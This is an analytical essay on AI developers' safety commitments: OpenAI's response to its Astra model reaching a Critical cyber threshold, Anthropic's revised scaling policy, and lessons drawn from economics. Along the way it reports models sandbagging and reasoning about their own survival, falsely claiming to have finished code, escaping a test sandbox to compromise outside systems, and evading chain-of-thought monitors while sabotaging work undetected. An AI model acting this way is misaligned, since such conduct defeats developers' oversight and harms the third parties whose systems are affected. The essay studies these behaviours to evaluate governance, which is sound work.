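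That could be a good reason for dropping the category, but Anthropic did not publish the evidence or say that this was its conclusion. OpenAI handled a similar removal better when it stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, explaining that the risk needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* strongly criticizes much else in the document but agrees with that decision. Because Anthropic gave no explanation, researchers could not tell which finding about cyberattacks would have brought the category back, which left them with less to work on. Claude Mythos Preview made the question pressing two months later.

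### Triggers that people might have written in 2020

Standards can also slip when nobody has written them down. Some people therefore argue for "retroactive" if-then commitments. They want developers to act as though they had committed to the triggers a sensible person would have chosen several years ago, before people got used to today's models. A commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have now done such things, or come close. Supporters of retroactive commitments think developers should therefore stop until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and those protections are in place. They think this applies even if it is debatable whether a model has strictly met the condition, because a system that may be dangerous is reason enough to stop.

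GPT-5.3-Codex shows why this argument appeals to people. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research tested the model for deception and found that it was rare. The model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases it reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This would have seemed clearly alarming in 2020, but in 2026 OpenAI reported it in one paragraph of a system card and released the model.

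The main reply is that early triggers can be wrong. People in 2020 had to guess which behaviours would come with danger, and they pictured a deceptive AI as one with the ability and intention to do great harm. But a model can also count as deceptive for falsely reporting that it has finished a piece of code, as one programmer complained that GPT-5.3-Codex did. OpenAI's framework, for example, included persuasion as an early category of concern, but the company and one of its critics both later thought it did not belong there.

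Another weakness of retroactive triggers is that whoever writes one today already knows what models have done and can choose a condition they have met. The value of an if-then commitment comes largely from people accepting it before they know whom it will hurt, and nobody accepted a retroactive trigger in advance. The argument is stronger as a demand that developers explain themselves. Plenty of people published dated thresholds and warnings years ago. When a model does what one of them described, a developer that carries on should be able to say what it has learned since then that shows the old trigger was mistaken, not just that people have got used to the behavior.

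### Drafting a commitment that is harder to loosen

The most useful remedy is to specify the test along with the trigger. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but it still had none for long-range autonomy ten months after its framework named that capability. A developer that has no test yet can at least write down what it will do until it has one. Developers also need a rule for tests that have become too easy for models. The rule could name a harder replacement or treat the trigger as met. Anterola and colleagues want several companies to share a measurement procedure that auditors can check, so that no company can change the test alone.

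Worked borderline cases would help make the wording clearer. OpenAI could have included this one: "A model is High in cybersecurity and we have no reliable test of its autonomy. Are misalignment safeguards required?" A one-word answer in April 2025 would have prevented most of the dispute, and if people inside the company had disagreed about the answer, they would have found out before it mattered. Anthropic could have asked what follows if three of 16 researchers think a model could replace a junior colleague. Such cases take little time to write, and researchers could use them to see which uncertain results would count.

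A developer could judge each model under the policy in force when testing began, so that any change that lowers a requirement applies only to later models. Changes that raise a requirement could take effect at once. The developer could still correct a bad rule, but would no longer be tempted to do so for the sake of a model that is about to be released.

No drafting can remove all ambiguity, so the text should name someone to resolve what remains. OpenAI's framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but that provision does not apply to questions about what the framework requires of a covered model. The group also advises on whether to launch these models. A better adjudicator would have no part in the launch decision and would publish its interpretation and reasons before the release.

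Developers have a reason to resist precise commitments. thezvi observes that California's law punishes OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. A company that expects such treatment may prefer to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under the California law. Its table of cyber tiers gives descriptions and examples but attaches no particular safeguard to each tier, and most of its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory". OpenAI has not linked this to the dispute, and a document that must satisfy several laws may need general language. Still, the developer that writes the most precise commitment is the easiest to catch breaking it, so precision is unlikely to last unless lawmakers or customers require it of every developer.

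## What developers did when a trigger was met

When a model meets a trigger, outsiders can compare what a developer promised with what it did. In an early case, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but they were manageable and did not stop a launch. OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026 with a model called Astra, because its framework called for halting development at the threshold in question.

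### What OpenAI had promised

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, because the model could do harm before any customer used it. Fortune (2026) describes the promised halt as a pause in development that would give OpenAI time to work out further protections.

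The agreed response was therefore clear about stopping but vague about starting again. OpenAI had described safeguards for High models but left those for Critical models to be worked out when needed. The framework also had no default for inconclusive evidence, which mattered because for most of August OpenAI could not tell whether Astra was Critical.

### From the first finding to the release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert assessments and several days of internal tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised stricter isolation for testing, tighter limits on network access and tools, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused any internal work with Astra that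 did not yet meet these requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

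On 1 September OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into its training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in one widely used piece of software. Astra did much better on this than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

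These results are strong evidence of a dangerous capability, though someone could dispute whether they show success against "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI did not argue for a lower rating on those grounds.

In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later but restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

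### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's statements describe several overlapping pauses, and a July incident complicates the account. During a test, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs of advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Workload by workload, under new controls |
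| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the incident, exact date not given | Two weeks later |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | As each workload complied |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not given | Still on hold on 1 September |

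The two-week pause attracted the most attention, but the finding about Astra probably did not prompt it. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it had lasted two weeks by then, it began no later than 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Early test results may have contributed, but on 1 September OpenAI said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident.

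The new safeguards may also have had other causes. OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi, who quotes the interview, concludes that the incident and the new capabilities both played a part and that misalignment was perhaps the main reason. All three could have contributed, but only the capability finding was a trigger in the framework.

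OpenAI's pause of Astra work on 7 August is the action most likely to have been the response agreed in advance. It came within a day of the finding, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI continued some training and testing of the model because that work already met the new requirements.

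Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the halt was supposed to begin. If it was supposed to begin with a formal rating, the halt never had any effect, because OpenAI made the rating and approved the safeguards on the same day. If it was supposed to begin as soon as the company could not rule out the capability, all Astra development should have stopped on 7 August, at least until OpenAI had specified adequate protections. OpenAI's approach makes sense on safety grounds, since a training run in a properly isolated environment is less dangerous than one with a route to the internet. But it was not a halt in development, and it let the company decide which work could continue.

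OpenAI resumed the largest run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, four days before it formally rated the current version. By then it had put new safety and security requirements in place, but outsiders could not have checked the run against them beforehand because the framework did not include them.

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If running the monitored models took up half the computing power in a training run, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

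Astra came out 27 days after the August announcement, so the finding delayed the launch by less than four weeks. OpenAI's conduct shows that a developer will accept a delay of weeks, but it is weak evidence of whether one would accept the years-long delay that Karnofsky feared at Anthropic.

### Whether the safeguards matched the promise

Most of the controls that OpenAI announced on 7 August also appear in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the finished model. The card describes stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and restricted that use at first.

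It is harder to say whether these measures met the framework's standard that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critic had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that even for High models, nobody could tell what level of assurance would be enough, or use the general principles OpenAI listed to work out how secure the company was. There was less to compare with for Critical models, and OpenAI had to write the standard and judge its own compliance with it in the same four weeks.

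Some of the evidence OpenAI published is encouraging. When attackers used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had further filters behind the model's own refusals. In tests designed after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

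Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified how the cheating tests related to Astra's training. This matters because a model trained on something close to the test may behave well there but badly elsewhere.

The system card also reports a weakness in one of the main safeguards, OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down while working). Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

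OpenAI replies that these tests were adversarial and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a monitor will also raise fewer flags if a model is better at hiding what it does, so a lower count is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is harder to monitor. The company's detectors of internal activity, which do not rely on written reasoning, may make up for some of this loss. Measuring how much would help show whether the safeguards are sufficient.

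### Rewriting the framework in the same weeks

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would change the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. The company thought the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

The July incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on models that its staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, and did not cover every test in which a model could use tools. Constantin reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped because, according to the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also not applied the safeguards it used at the time for its released products to the model in testing. It later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

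A framework built around capability thresholds can easily miss this, because a developer doesn't know which safeguards a model needs until it has finished testing what the model can do. OpenAI's new rule avoids the problem by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, whether or not anyone has found the particular model to be dangerous.

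OpenAI applied the old threshold to Astra and rated the model at the higher level, and the changes it described in August added requirements. This makes the rewrite look less like an attempt to escape the commitment, even though it came just as a model met it. Later models are the greater concern. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Until it publishes the replacement, a researcher cannot know whether a Critical rating will still call for a halt or whether the new operating rules will serve that purpose instead.

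### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. No capability threshold required this pause. OpenAI had described tighter network controls about a month earlier, so either those controls had failed or they did not yet cover that model.

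The September pause seems to have been broader than anything the company did in August under its framework. Incidents have some advantages as a prompt for action, because people inside a company can see that something went wrong and don't have to argue about whether a test score implies a capability. But they prompt action only after something has gone wrong, and the next incident may do far more damage than this one appears to have done.

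Anthropic had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, but it also paused some training. The day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training over concerns about attacks by AI agents. Both developers responded to incidents by pausing work, regardless of what their policies contained about capabilities.

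#### Triggers for the people on duty

OpenAI has since turned part of this reaction into guidelines for "safety cases" in training, which it published on 28 September, the day it made the second pause public. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration that its own documents do not yet meet.

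According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), the team that wants to start or continue a major run of reinforcement learning at OpenAI writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

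The guidelines also contain an automatic trigger, which stops the affected training if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This is close to the software that DellaVigna and colleagues had in mind when they suggested that only automatic switching would overcome an organisation's inertia. Follow-through should be almost certain, because the run stops unless someone acts.

The trigger can miss problems, however, because someone may acknowledge an alert without understanding it. The monitors are also meant to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, so an unfamiliar kind may never produce an alert. In August, OpenAI described a stricter rule for alerts that people have seen. The teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but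 it relies on the teams to carry out the pause.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself breaks down. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes to reach people, who could spend another 30 deciding what to do. A model could therefore continue for about an hour before the system began to stop it. Faster detection and fewer false alarms would do more to shorten that hour than a faster switch.

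These operational triggers supplement a capability threshold but don't replace it. It is easy to verify that an alert went unanswered, and responding to one delays only a single run. But a model can be very good at cyberattacks without ever setting off an alert inside the company, and a rule about alerts would then give the developer no reason to restrict what customers can do with the model.

### Two releases in April 2026

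Four months before the Astra finding, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 under a framework with a cyber threshold, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview under a policy without one.

OpenAI followed its framework when it rated GPT-5.5 High and added the matching safeguards, but it had started preparing well before then. In December 2025 it was already assuming that new models could reach High, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*. It was building several layers of safeguards and setting up an advisory council that would include experienced cyber defenders. By February it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

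By April, OpenAI had working safeguards and a routine for applying them. The decision about GPT-5.5 therefore resembled the case of the city letters that were already going out before the trial, where evidence was most likely to lead to a change. If the commitment made a difference, it probably did so in the months before the launch, by giving engineers a reason to have the safeguards ready, so looking only at the launch would miss its effect.

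Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though its policy did not require this. The model had done better than GPT-5.5 in simulated attacks, so a stricter response was reasonable. Even without a commitment to do so, Anthropic may have wanted to give defenders a head start, or feared damage to its reputation if criminals used the model.

Still, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold, outsiders could not have predicted the restriction from it or known what would lead the company to lift it. If a research team had shown that a new filter stopped nearly all misuse of the model, it could have argued under OpenAI's framework that the safeguards for a High model were now sufficient. Anthropic's policy set no such standard, so the team would have had to persuade the company that the result mattered at all. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*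 (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on new benchmarks for the latest cyber capabilities. These could help supply the missing threshold if the company also states how it will respond when a model reaches it.

### What would show that a commitment made the difference

A developer that keeps its commitment might have done the same thing without it. In the worked example above, a commitment that raised the share of findings the developer acted on from 30% to 90% added 1.59 units per model. If the developer would have acted on 80% without the commitment, it would add only about 0.27 units. Someone who sees only what the developer does after committing can't tell these cases apart, because the developer acts on 90% of findings in both.

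Cases without a commitment are more informative. Mythos Preview's developer restricted the model without having committed to do so. That outcome is 2.7 times as likely if uncommitted developers restrict such models 80% of the time as it is if they do so 30% of the time. This is modest evidence that developers don't always need a commitment to restrict a dangerous model, but it comes from a single case, and the company had long promoted safety policies and might be more willing to act than most.

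The Astra case is a better comparison, because OpenAI treated two of its models differently at the same time. It required monitoring for training and tests on every model at least as capable as Sol, largely because of the July incident. On 7 August, once it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security requirements to Astra and to other cyber work. The extra measures for Astra are the ones most plausibly due to the finding. OpenAI might have taken them after the same finding even without a framework, since any sensible company would be more careful with a model that can break into hardened systems. But the speed of the response and its reference to a named threshold suggest that people at least knew from the framework what to do next.

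For the other pauses, OpenAI would have to release records to settle the question. The most useful would be its launch and training schedule from before the tests, which would show what the company had planned. Dated minutes could then show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause because of the threshold, or whether leaders had already decided on one after the July incident. The strongest evidence that the commitment constrained anyone would be a record of people rejecting less disruptive options because the framework did not allow them.

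Some of this information probably exists already. Control Room tracks the jobs that run models across OpenAI's research systems, so its logs could show what stopped and when, and also why if staff recorded the reasons. The dissenting reports and vetoes in the September guidelines would add the arguments on each side. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that commitments OpenAI made to state attorneys general during its restructuring cover these decisions, including how it supervises untested models and how soon it resumes work after an incident. If so, officials would have grounds to ask for the records even if the company wanted to keep them private, and outside assessors could examine them without publishing trade secrets.

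OpenAI announced the August result itself, and it had good reason to publicise a case in which it slowed down. Estimating how often companies follow through would therefore also require records of every occasion when staff thought a model might have met a trigger, including those where the company decided the model had not and launched on schedule.

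## Credibility and the freedom to revise

OpenAI delayed Astra by less than four weeks when it could not rule out that the model was Critical. Anthropic's promise might have required a pause lasting years, and the company withdrew that promise in February 2026, before any of its models had clearly met the relevant thresholds. Some people thought Anthropic had broken a commitment, while others thought it had corrected a bad policy. Economists have argued about similar cases since the 1970s, because governments and central banks also make promises they later want to change.

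### Why a good promise looks bad when it falls due

Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain. If it announces that it will never build dams there, and people believe it, they will build their houses elsewhere. But people can guess that once houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them. So they build there, and the government pays for the dams. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) use this example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* to show that a policymaker who always does what is best from now on can end up worse off than one who has to follow a rule. This can happen even if the government isn't short-sighted and its aims never change. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

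The mathematics needs only two periods. Let π₂ be the policy that the government chooses in the second period, and let x₁ and x₂ be what other people do in the first and second. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect, through a function X₁. What they do later depends on both π₂ and x₁, through a function X₂. Everyone agrees on a measure of welfare, S. A government that waits until the second period to choose treats x₁ as settled and picks the π₂ at which

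∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that chooses π₂ at the start and sticks to it should instead pick the one at which

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [ ∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁ ] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do in the first period, multiplied by the value of what they do. A government that waits to choose its policy ignores this term, because it can no longer change what people did in the first period. If people would behave the same way whatever policy they expected, the term is zero and the promise is pointless.

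In an if-then commitment, π₂ is the agreed response, and x₁ is everything people do because they expect the developer to carry it out. Engineers finish safeguards to avoid a pause, researchers design studies around the trigger, and some people take jobs at the company because they trust it to stop. The worked example above left out these benefits, which come before any result. By the time a model meets the trigger, the developer has already received them and only the loss from pausing remains, so it will be tempted to conclude that the promise no longer makes sense.

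A developer that changes its mind about a promise may be right to do so, because it may have learned something since making it. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even if nobody learns anything new, so we can't use it to tell whether the change comes from temptation or from new evidence, and the developer will give much the same explanation in both cases.

Credibility is also a matter of degree. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best plan it can and then abandons it with some constant probability, which the public knows. That probability is much like one minus the developer's follow-through. In the worked example, low follow-through only wasted findings. Here it also does harm earlier, because engineers who expect their company to drop the promise have less reason to hurry.

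### A way out that comes at a price

Central banks have a version of the flood-plain problem. A government can lower unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. People learn to expect this, so in the end prices rise faster and unemployment is no lower. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do. But such a banker may respond too little to a large shock, such as a jump in oil prices, and let a recession get much worse than necessary.

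Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* summarises a compromise that Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992. The government may overrule the central banker, but only if it accepts a penalty. Overruling would be worth the penalty only after a large shock, and the banker, knowing this, then gives way enough to avoid being overruled. The bank therefore responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones. The great advantage of this arrangement is that nobody has to list the exceptional circumstances beforehand, because the penalty discourages the government from overruling the banker in ordinary ones.

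The same idea works with the numbers from the earlier example, in which a flagged model has a 29.6% chance of being dangerous and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100. Suppose the loss from holding a model back is usually 10 but is 40 one time in five. Suppose also that the developer would suffer only a quarter of any harm itself. Its own expected loss from releasing a flagged model is then 7.4, so if it is free to choose, it releases all of them. For every 1,000 models, the total losses to everyone are:

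| The developer | Holding back loses 10 | Holding back loses 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses freely | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Must hold every flagged model | 2,350 | 6,400 | 3,160 |
| May break its promise at a price | 2,350 | 5,000 | 2,880 |

The penalty for breaking the promise has to be at least 2.6 units per flagged model, or the developer will break it every time. If the penalty is above 32.6 units, the developer keeps the promise even when doing so causes harm. A penalty near the bottom of this range is better if it benefits nobody, as when a company loses its reputation. Above about 10.4 units, that loss outweighs the gain from flexibility, and the rigid rule does better.

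An AI developer that breaks a voluntary promise mostly faces embarrassment, lost staff and lost trust. Nobody has measured these consequences well, but a rule for revising the promise can make them more severe.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The promise would lapse if the Bank expected inflation to be 2.5% or more 18 to 24 months ahead, if the public's longer-term expectations of inflation became unstable, or if low rates threatened financial stability. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and the Bank's forecasts implied that it would take about three years to fall to 7%.

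Unemployment was already 7.1% in official figures published in January 2014. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with looser guidance, saying that it would look at a range of measures of the economy's spare capacity and that any rate rises would be gradual. It did not raise rates until November 2017.

The Bank had used unemployment as a sign of how much the economy could grow before prices rose too fast. Employers then hired much faster than the Bank expected, while output per worker stayed weak, so unemployment fell without the recovery it was supposed to indicate. The Bank had written its escape clauses with inflation and financial instability in mind, so none of them covered a misleading indicator. AI developers have had similar trouble with tests of biological knowledge, which models passed before anyone could show that using the models made novices dangerous.

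The mistake did little harm because the Bank had promised only to leave rates alone until unemployment reached 7%, and to reconsider after that. If it had promised to raise rates at 7%, it would have had to break its promise or risk stopping the recovery. A trigger that starts a review is much safer to get wrong than one that starts a fixed response, but it also commits its author to less. People who had taken 7% as a signal that rates would soon rise learned not to rely on such thresholds, and the Bank didn't set another.

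### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, dropped that language. It now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund compared the two versions:

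| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards are not ready | Commitment, with an escape clause | Dropped |
| ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | Commitment | Commitment, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Commitment for later models | Recommendation to the industry |
| Showing that highly automated AI research is safe | Commitment | Recommendation to the industry |
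| Safeguards for future capability levels | Two levels ahead | Next level only |

Anthropic weakened its commitments about future safeguards, mainly by changing the default, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Under the earlier policy, the company aimed for strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if other developers do, or if it has a clear lead.

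Some of the new commitments are firm. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better and are no more expensive, it will make a significant effort to match them. Anthropic also added a risk category, "high-stakes sabotage", for models that might use their access to sensitive systems to interfere with how later models are trained or used. When a model reaches the threshold for this category, Anthropic must describe the model's capabilities and how it is monitored. Staff can still report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

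Anthropic relies on its Risk Reports for decisions about the most dangerous models. The reports also cover models that only its own staff use, if these pose significantly more risk than the public ones. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it went ahead and identify any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations to the industry. If it went ahead partly because rivals' models were already creating much of the risk, its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Outside review is compulsory much less often, only when a model could, for instance, fully automate the work of large, leading research teams in a field that matters for international security, and Anthropic decides that it has significantly redacted the report.

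Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets non-binding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company says it will publicly grade its own progress. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by people or models.

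Within six weeks, Anthropic had met two of its goals by starting "moonshot" research projects on security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals involved starting or describing work, and neither shows how the company will treat a goal that would slow down a launch. But Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

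#### Three more versions by the end of May

Anthropic amended the policy three times in the next three months, but none of the amendments restored the commitment to pause. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic could still pause development whenever it thought it should, even if the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chose. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

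Version 3.2 partly answered the complaint that Anthropic decided for itself when outsiders could look. The trust can now ask for a review even when the policy doesn't require one, though it is still part of the company's own governance.

### The argument over dropping the pause

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. Some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity, so he doesn't think the race is a coordination problem in which each side would stop if the others did. He also argues that the pause wouldn't persuade governments, because a developer reaches the gray zone long before it can show that its model is dangerous. Anthropic would look alarmist, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit.

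He also thinks the old promise made the company's safety work worse, separately from the pressure it put on risk assessments. In his view, a good target is ambitious but achievable. Making models resist jailbreaks on biological weapons was such a target, and he believes Anthropic would not have made its models as robust without the policy. Protecting model weights from states was not such a target. Teams could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste their time or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement never applied. Even the ASL-3 security work may have drawn attention away from less glamorous measures that protect against many kinds of attack.

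Anthropic could have kept the promise and used its escape clause later. Karnofsky considers that defensible but thinks it would have left staff with two incompatible plans, one for what they could do and one for what they had promised. He also expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and teach other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

The critics reply that people had relied on the promise. One of them says that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that nobody told him it depended on what rivals did. Others say that people chose careers because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but he says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, or of decisions anyone made because of it.

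A deeper objection is that if Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, the policy was never a commitment. On this view, a pause really depended on whether the company's leaders still thought it was a good idea, and the policy's triggers did not include that condition. Karnofsky answers that the revision took a year of hard work, so the company was not changing the policy at will. He would like some friction, but wants people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that loosening is wrong. The year of work does show that the company found the policy hard to change, but the friction was internal, and outsiders who had relied on the promise had no part in the decision.

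The promise to pause was useful to the extent that people behaved differently because they expected Anthropic to keep it, which is the effect Kydland and Prescott's extra term represents. Karnofsky thinks a public goal, backed by leaders who will be annoyed if staff miss it, provides most of the same pressure. His best evidence is the work on jailbreaks. But Anthropic did that work under the old policy, when missing the target could in principle have stopped a launch, so it can't show that embarrassment alone is enough. The Roadmap will be a better test once it includes a goal that conflicts with a release date.

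Only some of Anthropic's reasons were new. Its experience of the gray zone was new, because METR had assumed in its 2023 proposal that tests would be more conclusive than they turned out to be, and a long laboratory trial had since failed to settle the question. The distortion of safety work was also hard to predict. The argument about rivals, however, was available from the start, and METR had proposed an escape clause to deal with it. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. A company that gives this as a reason years later, when the promise is about to become hard to keep, looks much more like Kydland and Prescott's government.

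Some critics add that Anthropic helps determine how much political support a pause has, and that it should openly call for one if it can't stop alone. Anthropic says it is making the case for effective government involvement and plans to publish proposals for rules that get stricter as the risk grows. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, think the company is still doing less than its argument implies. They reason that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone.

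Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to see it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a Risk Report admitting such a risk would attract much less attention than a broken promise to pause. But they had already doubted that the company would pause. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

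Anthropic also had more modest options. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its Roadmap goals. It could also have promised a short pause, such as 30 days in which outsiders would examine the evidence. The old commitment was unattractive largely because nobody could say when a pause would end. A fixed limit would have made the loss predictable while still giving the company a reason to prepare. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a leading developer can survive a delay of several weeks, though Anthropic didn't have that evidence in February.

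### How the escape clause grew

Anthropic's defenders point out that its commitments were always conditional. That is truer of the later versions than of the first.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example given was a case where a clearly bad actor was so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified. Version 2.0, from October 2024, broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. According to Williams and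 Freund, the clause was in a footnote, which may explain why so many people missed it.

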